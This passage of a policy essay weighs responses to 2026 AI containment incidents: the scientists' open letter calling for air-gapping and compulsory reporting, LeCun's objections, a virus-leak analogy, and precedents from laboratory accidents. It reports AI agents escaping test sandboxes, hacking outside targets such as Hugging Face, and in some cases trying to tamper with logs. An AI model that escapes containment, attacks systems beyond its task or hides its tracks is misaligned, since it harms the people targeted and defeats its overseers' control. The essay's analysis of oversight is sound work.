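Walsh was one of about 400 scientists who published an open letter on 13 October. The list had grown to 499 names by 19 October, according to InfoCom. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the three recommendations, which amount to this:

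1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately. They should start by air-gapping the models, which means disconnecting them from outside networks.
2. An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should standardise safer ways of giving models access to the internet. It should also record and track containment failures.
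3. Organisations must report containment failures to that body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The signatories argue that voluntary commitments are not enough, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They published the letter after six companies had signed the White House accord, which has no enforcement mechanism. In passages quoted by dpa-AFX, they say reports should be compulsory so that researchers can learn from mistakes and companies can be held accountable for them. The scientists also warn that, without immediate changes, future incidents will do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

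The record of laboratory accidents supports compulsory reporting. Canada, where reporting is compulsory, has recorded far more incidents than researchers have found worldwide by searching journals and the press. The definitions differ, but most laboratory accidents clearly go unpublished unless someone has to report them. The AI companies' own searches also support compulsory reporting, since Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its four hacking incidents.

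The case for an international body is less certain. WHO could not close Bedson's laboratory in 1978, despite its inspectors' reservations. It later helped gather the world's declared smallpox stocks in two places, which required the agreement of the governments that held them. Before the AI incidents, Fortune (2024) reported a statement in which scientists called for national authorities to respond to such incidents and, in the long term, an international body. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has raised the idea of a "technology stability board" with other G7 governments.

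In an Observer commentary, an adviser to companies on AI accepts the call for immediate containment but doubts that governments will agree on anything substantial soon. The adviser wants large customers, such as banks and hospitals, to write safety requirements into their contracts with AI companies, and insurers to make them a condition of cover. Insurers have previously refused to renew cyber policies for companies that did not use multi-factor authentication. Such requirements could improve the products that companies buy, but nobody had bought the prototype that did most of the hacking in July. A bank's contract would also have to cover the developer's internal tests, and the developer could refuse.

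The same writer warns that if buyers wait, the rules will follow a serious incident and be "written in a hurry" by people without the necessary expertise. The law that followed the Birmingham accident is a counterexample, because it took more than two years and drew on proposals from 1974 and 1975. The funding pause fits the warning better. Officials defined it so broadly that it stopped work on MERS in mice that even a prominent critic of the ferret studies agreed should resume.

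Air-gapping would also limit the many AI products that need internet access to be useful, since the first recommendation covers deployment as well as testing. According to InfoCom, the signatories recognise this and describe the balance between safety and what a model may do as a major challenge. The drawback is much smaller for a hacking test on an unreleased model, and Anthropic has already cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

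### LeCun's case that the sandboxes were to blame

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as calling the incidents "totally preventable". He blames poor oversight and sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and thinks many AI companies do not understand cybersecurity.

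The signatories agree with much of this. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they describe some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Walsh also thinks that cutting OpenAI's test environment off from the internet could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The disagreement is about what should follow. *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an opinion column in Argentina's Perfil, points out that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also blames OpenAI's managers but concludes that companies should answer for such failures. LeCun concludes that there is nothing to fear.

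The laboratory cases favour Bessent's conclusion. Bedson's staff handled smallpox on an open bench, and CDC's staff used a method meant for bacteria that do not form spores. Both accidents were preventable and led to binding rules. Containment rules exist largely because people who know the correct procedure do not always follow it.

LeCun's claim that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" is weaker. OpenAI asked its agents to exploit flaws inside a test, but some of them tried to tamper with logs after leaving it. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident, the model usually continued until it had unambiguous evidence that its targets were real. It is unclear whether engineers can keep a sandbox sealed as models get better at finding holes in it. Ordinary care would have prevented Anthropic's four hacking incidents, because someone had left the connection open. OpenAI's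 agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, though the company had had warnings since May.

LeCun also worries that large companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. He has an interest here too, because he founded his own company, AMI Labs. The kill switch bill would exempt most newcomers because its cost and revenue thresholds are high, but bills can change, and Anthropic is drafting one.

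### Rasmussen's retelling of the incidents as virus leaks

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks AI companies have a freedom that her own field would never be allowed. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) retells the year's AI incidents as a series of virus leaks. A new virus escapes from "Lab 1" and infects a competing laboratory, and the public finds out only when Lab 1 has to admit it. "Lab 2" also leaks viruses, while boasting to officials about how dangerous its work is. After each episode, an imagined member of the public demands more, first asking for an investigation and finally insisting that the laboratories stop regulating themselves.

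Rasmussen notes that real virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. The two responses differ most in reporting and in the power to stop work. An American laboratory must immediately report the release of a select agent, and the federal select agent programme can suspend the laboratory's registration. Under California's reporting law, the Hugging Face breach did not count as a loss of control, because nobody was killed or injured.

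Until fairly recently, virologists had freedom similar to that of frontier AI developers, and they still have some of it. Bedson's laboratory worked under a voluntary scheme, and American regulators did not define inactivation until 2017. A laboratory that takes no federal money can legally do much of the research that the 2026 policy bars the government from funding. The select agent programme seldom suspends laboratories. Frontier developers are therefore in roughly the same position as a privately funded virologist working with a microbe that is not on the select agent list.

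The agents were also easier to stop than the analogy implies. Once a virus infects someone, it can spread without the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's prototype ran on computers the company controlled. OpenAI could have switched the prototype off at any time, but did not recognise the attackers as its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

### Possible reasons for the difference

One possible explanation for the difference is that the United States has no regulator that can inspect how frontier developers contain their models. The laboratory accidents give this explanation limited support. HSE did not use its legal powers over Bedson's laboratory, and Singapore passed a law even though it had no such regulator. The power to make rules mattered more, as Britain and the United States both tightened theirs under existing acts. The United States has no comparable act for AI models, so a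 general containment requirement would probably need a new act of Congress.

The US government can still act quickly, as it did in June when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, but that order did not cover test environments. The Trump administration also blocked American companies from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to models, and lifted that block only on 11 October, according to CNA. The EU has powers over developers, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Existing powers may reduce the pressure for new ones, as with the vaccine plant in Lanzhou.

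In 2014 the US government stopped the gain-of-function studies by withholding grants, and it left privately funded research alone. It could not use this tool, the quickest one, on frontier AI developers because they do not depend on research grants. But a government can still regulate privately funded work by law, as Britain does with laboratories.

**Commercial value.** Users of a valuable technology will defend it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that two days after the June order, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, were asking the government to reverse it. Their letter had more than 50 signatories, according to Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, and that rival models could do much the same things.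 The government lifted the controls before the end of the month, though the letter may not have been the reason.

Few of the laboratory accidents involved a commercial product, so they are a poor test of this explanation. The nearest case is Lanzhou, where the authorities withdrew a factory's vaccine licences but made no rule clearly linked to the leak. Scientific value did help some researchers during the funding pause, since MERS work with an obvious medical purpose was exempted within about two months.

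A developer that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. Employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July about slowing development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of slowing later with support from a third party. The flu researchers' moratorium of 2012 shows that rivals can stop together, but they were a small group and lost little compared with what an AI company might. The United States halted its own gain-of-function funding in 2014 even though researchers elsewhere could carry on. The stakes in AI are much larger, so that precedent is only mildly reassuring.

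The biological cases best support the simplest explanation, that four months is too short to expect binding measures. China issued its laboratory regulations within seven months of the Beijing SARS infections, Britain changed the regulator at Pirbright within a year, and Singapore took more than a year to pass its act. The funding pause was the only binding measure introduced within four months.

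Lack of time does not explain why no outside authority restricted the developers in the first few weeks, since imposing restrictions took a day in Birmingham. More time would not guarantee a law either. Britain still relied on a voluntary scheme when Parker fell ill, five years after the smallpox deaths in London.
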